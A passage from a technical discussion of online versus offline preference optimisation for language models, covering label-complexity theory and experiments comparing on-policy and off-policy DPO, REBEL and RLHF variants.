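This requirement applies to labels only if the learner doesn't explore deliberately, although Kim and colleagues describe it as inevitable for any learner, online or offline. Xie and colleagues add a term to the DPO objective that lowers the probability of responses from the reference policy, which pushes the learner to try others. For policies of the form above, this method needs on the order of d²/ε² labels to reach a regularised gap of ε, with no dependence on C. Because one response in each pair still comes from the reference policy, the number of labels still grows exponentially with the reward range, a dependence that Chen and colleagues removed.

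In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count the responses a learner labels separately from those it samples from a model, which they use to measure computation. Their theorem describes a problem with one hidden good response. To avoid labelling a large share of all possible responses, a learner can guess a θ that makes the hidden response likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d for a fixed η. Or it can sample from the reference policy until the hidden response appears, which takes about C draws.

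Their own algorithm draws many unlabelled pairs from the reference policy and requests a label only when the difference in a pair's features points in a direction that earlier labelled pairs don't cover well. If the good response appears once in 10,000 samples, the algorithm may have to generate tens of thousands of responses, but people don't have to label most of them. The number of labels is polynomial in d and doesn't depend on C.

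### What else could explain the advantage?

The experiments by Kim and colleagues are consistent with their theory but don't isolate the effect of coverage. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summarisation task. The on-policy version trained for five rounds, with new responses and labels in each, while the off-policy version made five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version kept improving, but the off-policy version got worse after its first pass.

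They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0% before training and 41.3% after three passes of off-policy DPO. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in its three rounds. The amount of optimisation was similar, so extra training steps don't explain the difference. But on-policy training used new labels in every round, and the comparison doesn't show how much the same number of labels on the original model's responses would have helped.

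Online methods can also do better because their labels come from a stronger judge than the offline baseline's labels. The comparisons by Lanchantin, Sun, Kim and their colleagues avoid this problem by using the same labeller for both.

Some online methods also change the policy that training aims for. If a method replaces the reference policy with the latest policy after each round, the penalties no longer set a fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the original reference. With exact optimisation, K rounds produce a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(Kηr), which is the same as multiplying η by K. Kim's team tested REBEL, a method of this kind, and its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy in some of their runs, so weaker regularisation may have contributed to their results.

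In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) report the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the coverage theory. They trained policies with 770 million parameters on four tasks, using an 11-billion-parameter gold model as the source of true preferences. Their online method labelled fresh responses with a smaller preference model trained on the same fixed comparisons that the offline method used. The online method still performed better than the offline one at the same KL divergence on all four tasks.

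The online method therefore had no new information about the gold model's preferences, and the C/ε² lower bound applies to it as much as to the offline baseline. Information in new labels can't explain why it did better. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that HyPO outperformed DPO with fresh responses but no new labels.

Tang's team then saved all the responses and labels from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. Even with the same data, the offline policy's results hardly improved, except on the Chatbot Arena task. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin's finding that the generator can lag a few steps behind. In another test, a policy trained on pairs from the final online policy was only slightly better than the starting model.

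DPO's need for all-policy coverage may explain the last result. Tang's team used a related loss that also compares only the responses in the data. Training on pairs of good responses doesn't teach the model to stop giving its own bad ones. On-policy training corrects the mistakes the model is currently making, whereas training on shuffled data may correct mistakes it no longer makes or hasn't yet made.

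Fresh responses thus seem to help by providing new information about preferences and by showing the model its current mistakes. The periodic RLHF experiment is the best evidence for the value of new information, because its offline baseline also trained the policy on fresh responses scored by a reward model. The main difference was whether the labels were for responses from the original model or from newer policies.
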